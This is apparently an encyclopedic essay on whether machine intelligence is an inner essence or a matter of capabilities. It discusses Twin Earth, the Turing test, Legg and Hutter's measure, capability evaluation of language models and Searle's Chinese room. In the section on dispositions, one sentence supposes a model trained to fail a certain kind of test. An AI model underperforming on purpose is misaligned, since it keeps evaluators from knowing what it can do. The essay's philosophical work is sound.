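# Essentialism and the capabilities view of intelligence in debates about machine minds

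## Two ways to define intelligence

Essentialism and the capabilities view are rival accounts of what makes something intelligent. Essentialists hold that intelligence is an inner nature that explains why intelligent beings behave as they do. Because this nature is distinct from the behaviour, a system could in principle behave perfectly and still lack it. On the capabilities view, being intelligent means being able to do what intelligent beings do, whatever the inner makeup. The two accounts almost never disagree about people, since everyone who reasons well does so with a human brain, but they do disagree about machines, which may do the same things by quite different means.

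Suppose a program gives good answers to every question people type to it. It finds the gap in a proof, explains why a joke fell flat, and copes when the questioner changes the subject halfway through. Mara calls the program intelligent and considers the matter settled, because answering hard and unfamiliar questions is most of what she means by the word. Tom agrees with her about every answer but thinks the matter is still open. He wants to know what produces the answers, because he can imagine two different things producing them and would call only one of them intelligence. Asking the program more questions won't settle their disagreement, since they already agree about how it would reply.

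Both attitudes have real defenders. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a passage that supports Mara's side by claiming that people would regard something that never moved but answered any question accurately as "profoundly intelligent". The passage is aimed at critics who think that general intelligence needs a body, and the writer who quotes it replies that no serious expert known to the writer demands a human one. Tom does not demand one either, and he would still have doubts if the program had arms and legs. The Long Now Foundation's *Life Intelligence Consciousness* describes critics who go further than Tom and hold that a model cannot be intelligent no matter what it does. Tom needs only the premise that behaviour does not settle whether the model is intelligent, while these critics also need a premise about what is inside the model or what could never be there.

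### Essence, and what water has to do with it

Here, an essence is a property that a thing must have to belong to a category. Cain (2012), in *Essentialism, Externalism and Human Nature*, gives the example that something must be a mammal to be human. Contemporary philosophers usually attribute essences to natural kinds, which are categories whose existence and membership do not depend on anyone's interests or judgement.

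The standard example is water, used by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, two American philosophers who revived essentialism in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where a colourless, odourless liquid falls as rain, fills the rivers and quenches thirst. The inhabitants call it "water", but its microstructure, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ, is different from that of the liquid on Earth. Putnam argued that it is not water. When speakers on Earth point at a glass and say "this is water", they presuppose that it contains the same liquid as most of the stuff that people on Earth call water. Putnam thought that two samples are the same liquid if and only if they share their important physical properties. The stuff on Earth is H2O, so the word as used on Earth applies only to H2O. As Cain points out, this was already true before the chemical revolution of the eighteenth century,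 when nobody knew the formula. Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* that if water is in fact H2O, then nothing could have been water without being H2O, even though chemists had to discover that water is H2O.

Suppose "intelligent" works the same way. The rain and the rivers correspond to what anyone can observe, such as solving problems, learning from mistakes and holding a conversation. The water in the glass corresponds to the familiar cases, chiefly human beings. These cases share some hidden structure that causes the observable behaviour, and a thing is intelligent if and only if it has that structure. Tom's program might then be like XYZ, showing the behaviour but lacking the structure, and so not be intelligent. People could have used the word correctly for thousands of years without knowing what the structure is, and researchers would have to discover it because a definition could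 not settle the question. Cain notes that, for an essentialist, something might not look like a dog and yet be one. In the same way, a being might show no intelligent behaviour at all and still be intelligent.

The comparison with water does not identify what would play the role of H2O in intelligence. Psychologists who study how children think about categories speak of a "placeholder" essence. The child believes that something inside makes a dog a dog but has no view about what it is. An essentialist who says only that something inside makes a thing intelligent has the same kind of belief. The American philosopher John Searle identifies the essence of intelligence with the causal powers of the brain, meaning what the brain can bring about because of its physical makeup. Other philosophers identify it with a certain kind of information processing, in whatever material. Cain sees no reason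 why even a thing's history, or its relation to human minds, could not belong to an essence, so essentialism about intelligence does not by itself favour Searle's answer or imply that only flesh can think.

"Fragile", like many words but unlike "water", applies to anything with a certain surface property, in this case breaking at a light knock. Glass, dry biscuits and thin ice are all fragile for different reasons, and nobody thinks that real fragility is the microstructure of glass. On the capabilities view, "intelligent" is a word of this sort, and Putnam's account allows this. Cain stresses that a word names a natural kind only because its users intend it to pick out whatever shares the hidden nature of the samples. A community could just as well have a word for anything with certain surface properties. Much of the disagreement between Mara and Tom is therefore about what speakers intend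 by "intelligent", or perhaps what they ought to intend.

There may also be no shared structure to find. Philosophers often say that Darwin's theory rules out an essence of dogs, because any property that dogs have now could be missing in their descendants. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes antirealists, who grant that some categories are more useful than others but deny that this is because they match natural kinds. Some writers similarly propose that intelligence has no single nature.

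### The habit of looking for essences

Tom's sense that the program could be missing something is an intuition, and the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie has given a reason to be careful with such intuitions. In *Essence and Natural Kinds* (2013), she argued that philosophers' judgments about cases like Twin Earth may reflect a habit of human thought that young children already have. If so, those judgments need independent support before anyone treats them as a guide to how the world is.

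A classic experiment by the psychologist Frank Keil, which Cain describes, provides good evidence for the habit. Keil showed children and adults a picture of a raccoon, then told them that the animal had been given dyed fur, plastic surgery, a smell sac and new behaviour. In a picture of the result, it looked like a skunk. Adults and children over seven consistently answered that it was a raccoon. *Childhood essentialism* (2025) classes the habit as a cognitive bias that can lead people to treat a social construction, such as the Indian caste system, as natural and unchangeable.

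Machines may also trigger the habit. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (2025) suggests that people might treat perfect robots as they treat duplicates of original artworks, as lacking some hidden property of the original, even when the robots match humans inside and out. This is a hypothesis, but it is awkward for Tom, because if people still feel that something is missing when the insides are the same, they are not responding to the insides.

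Essentialism could still be true. The habit that misleads people about caste serves them well with water. The difference is that chemists found water's structure, and showed that it explains how water behaves, without relying on anyone's intuitions about Twin Earth. Leslie's caution rules out one weak argument for essentialism, which rests only on a feeling that the program lacks something, but it doesn't support Mara's own view.

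### Evidence and definition

People often confuse the claim that intelligent behaviour is evidence of intelligence with the claim that intelligence is the ability to behave that way. Tom can easily accept the first without accepting the second. Similarly, astronomers know of many distant planets only because a star dims at regular intervals, but the planet is not the dimming.

Probability gives an exact way to state the difference between the two views. Let I stand for "the system is intelligent" and B for "the system has behaved intelligently on every test so far". B is evidence for I whenever P(B | I) is greater than P(B | not-I), and the larger the ratio of the first to the second, the stronger the evidence. An essentialist may think this ratio is enormous for human beings and much smaller for a machine whose designers built it to imitate human answers. Now let B cover everything the system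 is able to do, including what nobody has tested. On the capabilities view, P(B | not-I) is then zero by definition, because a system with all the abilities of an intelligent being but no intelligence would be a contradiction, like a vase that shatters at every light knock but is not fragile. An essentialist denies that the definition of intelligence rules out such a system.

Definitions from AI research tend to overlook this distinction. According to *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, they identify intelligence "without residue" with intelligent behaviour. Its examples differ, though. James Albus suggested in 1991 that intelligence is the ability of a system to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, which is plainly a definition. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, instead described how to "measure the intelligence of a system" by how well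 it reaches its goals when the task is varied, difficult and complex. An essentialist could use the same measure. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) makes a related complaint that outsiders can perceive intelligence only through behaviour, yet researchers rarely discuss the mechanism by which intelligence produces it. One of its examples is the general factor behind IQ scores. An account of the mechanism would explain, for instance, how that factor would help someone survive on a desert island.

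The same ambiguity surrounds Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. People often take passing as a sign of intelligence, as Rapaport (2026) notes. The philosopher Ned Block, in a text on edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, reads Turing as making the stronger claim that any machine that passes is necessarily intelligent, even if some intelligent machines fail. Block objects that a judge who had never had contact with technology might think a radio was intelligent. This is a serious problem for the stronger claim but a minor one for the weaker claim, since a sign can be useful even if it occasionally misleads. Rapaport thinks that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent. He may well be right about the social consequences, but that doesn't settle the disagreement between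 Mara and Tom.

### Behaviourism and functionalism

Behaviourism comes in two forms. One is the methodological rule that psychologists should study only external behaviour. The other is the doctrine that mental states are dispositions to behave, so that being in pain is being disposed to wince, groan and so on. A psychologist could follow the rule and still be an essentialist about intelligence. The doctrine is much closer to the capabilities view, which treats intelligence as the behaviourist treats all mental states. But the capabilities view concerns only intelligence, so someone can hold it and still think that pain is an inner state which some people hide completely. Critics sometimes overlook this difference. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of course notes on Searle's work, reports his diagnosis that a "behaviorist residue" in the Turing test makes people think a simulation of a mind must be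 a mind.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is. That role consists of what causes the state, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other mental states. The material that plays the role does not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* compares this to being a doorstop, which depends on what a thing does. For a functionalist, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that leads a person to look for aspirin if they believe it helps.

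Because their definition includes other inner states, functionalists, unlike behaviourists, have to look inside a system. Two chess programs might make the same move in every position, one by searching ahead and the other by looking the position up in a vast list. A functionalist can tell them apart by their inner organisation, even though their dispositions to move are identical. Functionalism therefore falls between Mara's view and Tom's. It conflicts with an essentialism that locates the essence of intelligence in biological material, but fits one that locates it in the processing. A functionalist can agree with Mara only by saying that, for intelligence in particular, the finer details of the organisation make no difference.

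### Intelligence, understanding, intentionality and consciousness

Arguments about machine minds often use "intelligence" and "understanding" close together, but the words mean different things. The definition of intelligence is disputed, though both sides connect it with solving problems, learning and acting well in new situations. Understanding means grasping something, such as what a sentence means or why a proof works. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates questions about the degree of understanding from questions about its form, meaning which processes or relations make up genuine understanding. On this analysis, disagreement over whether AI systems understand often comes more from different assumptions about the criteria than from different beliefs about the systems.

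Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. It has no special connection with intending to do things. Consciousness is subjective experience. A being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, a definition that *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses. The same volume reports that felt experience and cognitive ability are separable dimensions of the minds people attribute to AI. Scientists separate them too. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, asks whether AI systems can be "not only intelligent, but also conscious", which would be a pointless question if intelligence guaranteed consciousness.

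An argument can go wrong by starting with one of these words and ending with another. Searle's best-known argument, from 1980, concerned whether a computer running a program understands language. Thirty years later he restated its conclusion as one about consciousness and intentionality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original argument does not directly support this shift. Someone who rejects Searle's link between understanding and consciousness could say that a program creates understanding without consciousness, or that a sophisticated robot has the consciousness, desires and beliefs of a dog without understanding any human language.

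Arguments about philosophers' zombies can also conflate consciousness with intelligence. A zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. If zombies are possible, behaviour does not guarantee consciousness. Concluding that behaviour does not guarantee intelligence either requires another premise, that nothing can be intelligent without being conscious. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) calls that premise controversial and unnecessary to its own case for looking inside a system. That case is practical, because a definition that covers only external performance gives engineers no guidance about what to build. An argument from intelligence to consciousness would need the same premise. Even if Mara is right that the program is intelligent, it does not follow that the program feels anything.

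### Two labels

People who hold the simplest form of the capabilities view infer intelligence directly from observed performance. If a program answered well, they conclude that it is intelligent. "Naive capabilities view" is a descriptive label for this position that its holders did not choose. More careful holders of the capabilities view distinguish performance, which is what a system did on an occasion, from capability, which is what it would reliably do over a range of conditions.

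"Biophysical essentialism" is likewise a descriptive label, for Searle's view that a mind needs physical causal powers equivalent to those of the brain. Searle called his position biological naturalism, and he wrote far more about minds, thinking and understanding than about intelligence. The label does fit a 1980 sentence, quoted in *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), in which he reserves thinking for brains and for machines with "internal causal powers equivalent to those of brains". But "bio" could mislead, because Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, allows that people might one day make a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes.

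It is not clear who introduced either label. *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, in The Hedgehog Review, uses a related phrase, accusing Searle of "an artificial essentialism" for treating causal processes as the essence of what is real, in hearts as much as in minds.

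## The capabilities view and its best case

Most people who hold the capabilities view came to it because they wanted to build or measure intelligent machines, not through philosophy. They had to say what would count as success before anyone knew how the brain works. The view serves that purpose well because it lets a researcher compare a child, a crow and a computer on the same terms without settling how each one works.

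### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from the question "Can machines think?" but quickly replaced it. Answering it directly would have required defining "machine" and "think". If he took the definitions from ordinary usage, the answer would depend on something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. Instead, he described a game for a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in another room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and asks them typed questions to find out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help, probably best by telling the truth. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

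The machine therefore only has to do as well as a man pretending to be a woman, and plenty of men would do badly. Turing's forecast for the end of the century used a different figure. KubeDojo's *The Imitation Game* lists its terms as a computer with 10⁹ bits of storage (about 125 megabytes), five minutes of questioning, and at most a 70 per cent chance that an average interrogator would identify the machine correctly. The forecast could come true even if interrogators did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It was a prediction about engineering, though people have often treated it as a pass mark.

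Turing's paper does not define intelligence. He wrote that he was not attempting a definition, and he called the new question only "closely related" to the old one. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment at Daily Nous, points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in the paper after its title. Winning the game can't be a necessary condition for intelligence, since a man can fail to pass as a woman without being stupid, and a very intelligent machine might be bad at lying.

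The remaining reading is Ned Block's, on which passing is sufficient for intelligence. The rules of the game do not commit Turing to this. He may have thought only that the new question, unlike the old one, was clear enough to be worth asking. Easwaran finds it natural to read him as holding that intelligence consists in producing behaviour well suited to a range of circumstances. Turing would then be an early proponent of the capabilities view, although his game covers only one circumstance, a typed conversation.

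### Ends and environments

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon kept success as the test of intelligence but did not require imitation. In their 1976 lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they measured a system's intelligence by its "ability to achieve stated ends" in the face of variations, difficulties and complexities in the task. A thermostat achieves only one stated end, against one sort of disturbance, whereas a good chess player can cope with a wide variety of moves by an opponent.

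Newell and Simon (1976) also described intelligence when time is short as "making wise choices of what to do next". A program searching for a solution generates candidates one after another until one passes a test, and it is intelligent to the extent that good candidates come early. Suppose a problem has a thousand candidates, only one of which works, and there is time to try twenty. A program that tries them in random order succeeds 2 per cent of the time, while one that usually puts the right candidate among its first twenty usually succeeds. With unlimited time, both would always succeed, so their answers would not distinguish them.

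Newell and Simon also had a theory about what goes on inside an intelligent system. They held that symbols lie at the root of intelligent action, and they presented this as a scientific claim about nature, which experience could support or undermine. Experience can test the claim only if people can identify intelligent action without first checking for symbols. So far this favours Mara, who would say that the ability is the intelligence, so the measure defines it, and that symbols produce the ability. But Tom could compare the claim with the discovery that water is H2O. On his reading, the measure is only a way to find examples of intelligence, and the theory of symbols explains what those examples really are.

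In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they had in common. Nearly all described an individual dealing with some environment. Most mentioned success of some kind, and many stressed learning and new situations. Legg and Hutter condensed these into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They called this the essence of intelligence, but they meant the common content of the definitions, not a hidden nature. Their sentence also leaves out reasoning, planning and abstract thought. They treated intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and allowed that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might have the same effect.

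They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent, written π, and an environment, written μ, take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. This covers a great many goals, because an environment can give reward for winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is

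Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight, which halves with every extra bit.

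There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all be given equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test, for example, is expected to answer 10, because 2k is the simplest rule that fits. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58.

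A simple example with only three environments, whose complexities are 2, 3 and 5 bits, shows how the sum works. Agent A is a specialist and agent B is a generalist.

| Complexity K | Weight 2^(−K) | A's score | B's score | A's weighted score | B's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.025 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
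| Total | | | | 0.253 | 0.266 |

B wins because it does well in two environments where A does badly. The margin is small, since the simplest environment counts for eight times as much as the most complex one. If A had scored 0.95 in the simplest environment, the two would have tied. The result also depends on the computer that runs the programs, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If the simplest environment took one bit to describe on another machine, A would total 0.478 and B 0.391, reversing the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this dependence and had no elegant way to remove it, but they expected the choice between simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents.

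Their example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which plays superb chess but can do nothing else, so its total is very low. They ranked it below a crude learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, because the learner can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. Many people would hesitate to call the crude learner more intelligent, but they would probably agree that it has more of whatever Deep Blue lacked when someone changed the rules.

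The formula doesn't depend on what the agent is made of. Mathematically, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. Two agents with the same rule get the same total, even if one is a program and the other is a person pressing keys. Legg and Hutter wrote that the definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". They allowed that something without a goal might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but set this aside because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. This is a reason not to study hidden intelligence, but it gives no reason to think it impossible.

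### The claim that it has already happened

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks (2026) applied the capabilities view to current language models and answered yes. They started from a common informal definition, which the philosopher Tim Maudlin quotes at Daily Nous, that a system has general intelligence if it "can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for their university, they required both breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within them). A pocket calculator has superhuman depth in one domain and no breadth.

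They arranged the evidence in three tiers. The lowest, which they call the Turing-test level, covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They judged that leading language models had reached the first two tiers. Hardly any human reaches the third, so they thought it unfair to demand it of a machine. They also rejected perfection, mastery of every task and a humanlike makeup as requirements.

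People who share the capabilities view can still disagree about which capabilities matter. A common objection to calling language models intelligent is that they need far more data than children do. Chen and colleagues replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a year. Legg and Hutter would say this example is about skill at chess, because on their account handling a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, while intelligence is closer to learning quickly. In their formula, an agent that explores for a long time loses reward. A model's training would therefore count against it if the training is included in the agent's life, but not if measurement begins when the finished model meets a new environment.

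The authors wrote that people do not "peer inside" one another's heads to verify understanding but infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem solving, and that the same applies to machines. Turing had also appealed to how people judge other minds. Maudlin describes this sort of reasoning as inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what one observes. The hypothesis could be about an ability. Someone who hears a pianist play ten difficult pieces concludes that she could play others, and someone who sees a model solve ten kinds of problem might conclude that it could solve more. The hypothesis could also be about an inner state that causes the good answers. In that case, intelligence is a cause of the behaviour, and Tom was right about what kind of thing it is.

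The starting definition emphasises ability, and so does a remark that Ali Hasan quotes in the same discussion. Critics say that language models lack a model of the world. Chen and colleagues answered that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed, so they defined even a world model, which sounds like something internal, by what a system can do. The talk of verifying understanding fits essentialism better. On balance, they seem to hold the capabilities view but argue for their conclusion in language that an essentialist could also use.

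Maudlin objects that the inference should take account of everything people know about the machine. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but should stop trusting the glance after learning that many people are making convincing imitations. He is arguing against identifying intelligence with behaviour, but his point also matters if intelligence is only an ability, because how a system came to do well on some tasks affects how well anyone should expect it to do on others. An exam score, for example, is much weaker evidence of a student's ability if the student saw the paper in advance.

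### Why leave the mechanism out?

The best argument for the capabilities view is that intelligence seems to stay the same even when the mechanism changes a lot. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, note that people's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without a corresponding difference in intelligence. An animal and a person may be equally intelligent at a particular task despite their different brains. If intelligence were a mechanism, every difference in how the parts worked together would make a different intelligence. An essentialist can describe the mechanism abstractly enough that all these brains share it. Barack and Jaegle reply that even the abstract descriptions may differ between systems that behave equally intelligently, and that a description that leaves out enough detail is hard to distinguish from their own view.

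The reply is strong against anyone who wants a detailed human mechanism, but weaker against an essentialist who thinks the right abstract description exists and nobody has found it yet. Chemists also had to ignore many differences between samples of water before they found what the samples shared.

The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo argues from what the sciences need. Coelho Mollo, in *Intelligent Behaviour*, wants a notion that psychologists, animal researchers and AI researchers can all use. It should not favour one species, one kind of origin or one kind of mechanism in advance. It should also do some work that "cognition" and "rationality" do not already do, and fit reasonably well with how scientists use the word. He finds that existing definitions agree more than people think, and he builds his account from four features they share. An intelligent system, on this account, often enough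 behaves in ways that are

- general, or appropriate in a variety of circumstances;
- flexible, or appropriately responsive to new and uncertain circumstances;
- goal-directed, or appropriate to goals that the system plausibly has;
- adaptive, or appropriately changed by past dealings with the world.

He then treats the mechanism as a separate question, which he calls looking under the hood. One popular hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour comes from computation over internal representations, which are inner states that stand for things outside. He thinks this explains some intelligence at best, chiefly the very flexible and general kind that requires a system to store and recombine pieces of information. Simpler, map-like representations might be enough for navigation. On his account, a scientist can reject any of these explanations and still maintain that the animal or machine is intelligent.

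However, Coelho Mollo describes his four features as symptoms of intelligence rather than a strict definition. He doubts that most interesting scientific concepts have strict definitions. This protects him from Block's objection that a giant lookup table could behave like a person without being intelligent, since a useful working account may fail in contrived cases. But a symptom is not the illness, as with a fever, so someone could accept the whole account and still agree with Tom about what intelligence is.

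Locked-in syndrome, which can leave people almost unable to move, is a real case that raises the same point. Coelho Mollo accepts that a system permanently prevented from behaving may still be intelligent. He suggests that to call it intelligent, we have to ask whether it belongs to a type that usually behaves intelligently, or whether it still has the dispositions to behave intelligently but cannot show them. Watching the patient would not answer either question.

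### Performance and capability

The naive capabilities view fails because a system's performance doesn't always reflect its capabilities. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin describe a naive way to evaluate a model, which is to give it one problem under one set of conditions, credit it with the ability if it succeeds, and deny the ability if it fails. They then imagine a program that picks every word fragment at random, whatever it is asked. This program has a tiny chance of producing any answer that a real language model could produce, so with enough luck, the naive method would credit it with almost any ability.

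The obvious remedy is to require reliability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a model as capable of a task if its probability of solving it is at least δ, a level chosen to represent reliable success. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has about a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts, so a single success in that many attempts is weak evidence of reliability. A single failure can also mislead, because it may result from ambiguous wording or a fault in how the evaluators read the model's answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar problems.

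Testing for reliability requires only more evidence about behaviour, not an examination of the model's internals, although researchers sometimes move from claims about the first to claims about the second. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes reliable success to ensure that the model has the "intrinsic features" needed for the task. This is a reasonable further claim about causes, but the reliability threshold would be just as usable without it.

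Legg and Hutter use a thought experiment to separate success from intelligence. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Saying yes wins the note the first twelve times, but on the thirteenth it gets the player shot. A clever player says yes and dies, while a player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and live. They conclude that intelligence lies in doing what one could expect to succeed, given what one knows. Their measure therefore averages performance across environments instead of relying on a single outcome.

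Nobody could observe everything that Legg and Hutter's definition covers. The sum includes infinitely many environments, and no program can compute K for all of them. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore calls the measure a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly, and offers a workable substitute. Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passed a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter prefer to keep the strict definition and improve the tests. On their view, intelligence can't be read directly from test performance, but what the tests leave out is still only how the agent would act in other environments.

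### Dispositions

Phrases such as "would do" suggest a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has dropped. Barack and Jaegle define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. A student who is good at maths could solve problems she has never seen, so her ability is more than a record of the problems she has solved. Intelligence in this sense comes in degrees, from dismal to excellent, but there is a minimum below which a thing has none, just as a rock has no ability to play tennis.

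Dispositions usually have a basis in the makeup of the thing that has them, and Barack and Jaegle regard them as grounded in causal powers, although they do not argue for this. The capabilities view can therefore use the phrase "causal powers", which Searle favours, but it gives those powers a different role. Intelligence, like fragility, could need some causal basis in every case without needing the same one.

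A thing's internal structure also matters for knowing which dispositions it has. Barack and Jaegle borrow an example from the philosopher C. B. Martin, in which a wire can conduct electricity but is rigged to stop conducting whenever someone connects it to a battery. Every ordinary test would suggest that the wire can't conduct, but an engineer who opened the device would find that it can. Evaluators would face much the same problem with a model trained to fail a certain kind of test.

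Barack and Jaegle's main thesis is that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other people. A battery, a wire and a socket together are disposed to light a bulb, but no part of the set has that disposition alone. Barack and Jaegle think that intelligence is similar, because an agent's performance generally does not carry over to a new context. They conclude that different agents' intelligence cannot be compared on one scale. If they are right, Legg and Hutter's single number is a mistake, and Mara should say only that her program is intelligent in conversation with people like her. The conclusion seems stronger than the example supports, since people say that a fish can swim even though it swims only in water.

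### What a model can do when it tries

Even reliable success in a suitable context can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who correctly sorts a large collection of vases into genuine Ming and forgeries. He may have memorised the label on each vase, or he may be sorting them by condition, when the forgeries in this collection happen to be the battered ones. Either way, his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. Their real example is BERT, a language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave wrong answers, its performance dropped.

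The opposite mistake is to infer inability from failure. Kevin might misjudge vases in a badly lit room, and a language model that fails on a question may succeed when it is phrased differently. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model can do something if, under some set of background conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tried". They use quotation marks because they do not assume that models have wills. In their sense, a model "tries" to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding.

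They offer a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the problem changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when only irrelevant details change. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", an evaluator can replace 23 with 24, and separately reword the original question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model that is adding will answer 58 to the first and 57 to the second. A model instructed to say 57 whatever the question will answer 57 to both, so its correct answer to the original question was no evidence that it can add.

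In a full evaluation, the evaluator discards every output that fails the test and counts successes among the rest. If a model answers a hundred sums, twenty of its outputs fail the test, and 76 of the remaining eighty are correct, its success rate when trying is 95 per cent. The danger is that a model that hardly ever tried could have a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of problems, and suggest that evaluators might then examine its internal states.

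Up to this point the account mostly supports Mara. "Trying" suggests something internal, but the test for it uses only what the model would do if someone changed the question. Harding and Sharadin even grant that if Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, he could fairly be said to detect forgeries. His method disqualified him only because it would have failed on other vases.

Evaluators look at more than final answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that when models' scores on a test are too high to separate them, transcripts of their work still carry information about capability. In some domains, that information was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. Mara can accept this because written reasoning is something a model produces, and the evaluators use it to judge what the model can do.

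Harding and Sharadin make a larger concession about their own test. Behaviour never fully determines which explanation is best, and they accept that evaluators may have to look inside a model and intervene on its representations. If evaluators use what they find only to predict what the model would do with new problems, it is evidence of capability and consistent with the capabilities view. But Harding and Sharadin also say that a purely behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that would look the same under all conditions, such as "genuine" understanding of meaning and sensitivity to which words tend to occur together. Mara must then either say that a difference that could never show in the program's behaviour would not affect its intelligence, or look inside the program to decide whether its understanding is genuine, which is Tom's question.

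## The Chinese room argument

In the Chinese room, Searle imagined a system that answers questions as well as any person would, and he argued that it understands nothing. The system behaves as well as a defender of the capabilities view could ask, and Searle lets computer scientists choose the program. If he is right, essentialists have an argument as well as an intuition that something could still be missing.

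### Restaurant stories and strong AI

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) gives two examples of such stories. In one, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying or tipping. Readers would infer that he didn't eat it, although the story leaves this out. In the other, the hamburger pleases him and he leaves a large tip, so he presumably ate it. Schank's programs could give the same answers because they contained information about what usually happens in restaurants.

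Searle accepted that Schank's programs worked but objected to strong AI, his name for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states. For Schank's programs, this claim meant that the machine understood the stories and that the program explained how people understand them. Searle did not object to weak AI, the view that computers are a useful tool for testing hypotheses about the mind. He chose Schank's programs because he knew them best, but he thought the same argument applied to any program that simulates human thought.

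It was not entirely clear whether the computer or the program was supposed to understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schank attributed understanding to his group's computer in the title of a 1978 paper, but to the program, SAM, in the text. Several replies to Searle depend on this distinction.

Searle used "understand" in its literal sense. He thought people speak metaphorically when they say that an automatic door knows when to open, and that the metaphor comes naturally because tools serve human purposes. He accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood stories well in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. In his view Schank's computer, like his car and his adding machine, did not understand any story at all.

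### Inside the room

Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. He imagines being locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese and is not confident that he could tell it from Japanese or meaningless squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. The rules are formal, meaning that he can identify the symbols by their shapes alone. Finally, he receives a third batch, with more rules for which shapes to hand back in response to the shapes he is given.

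The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules the program and what he hands back the answers, but he knows none of this. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can distinguish his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. His answers in the two languages are now equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

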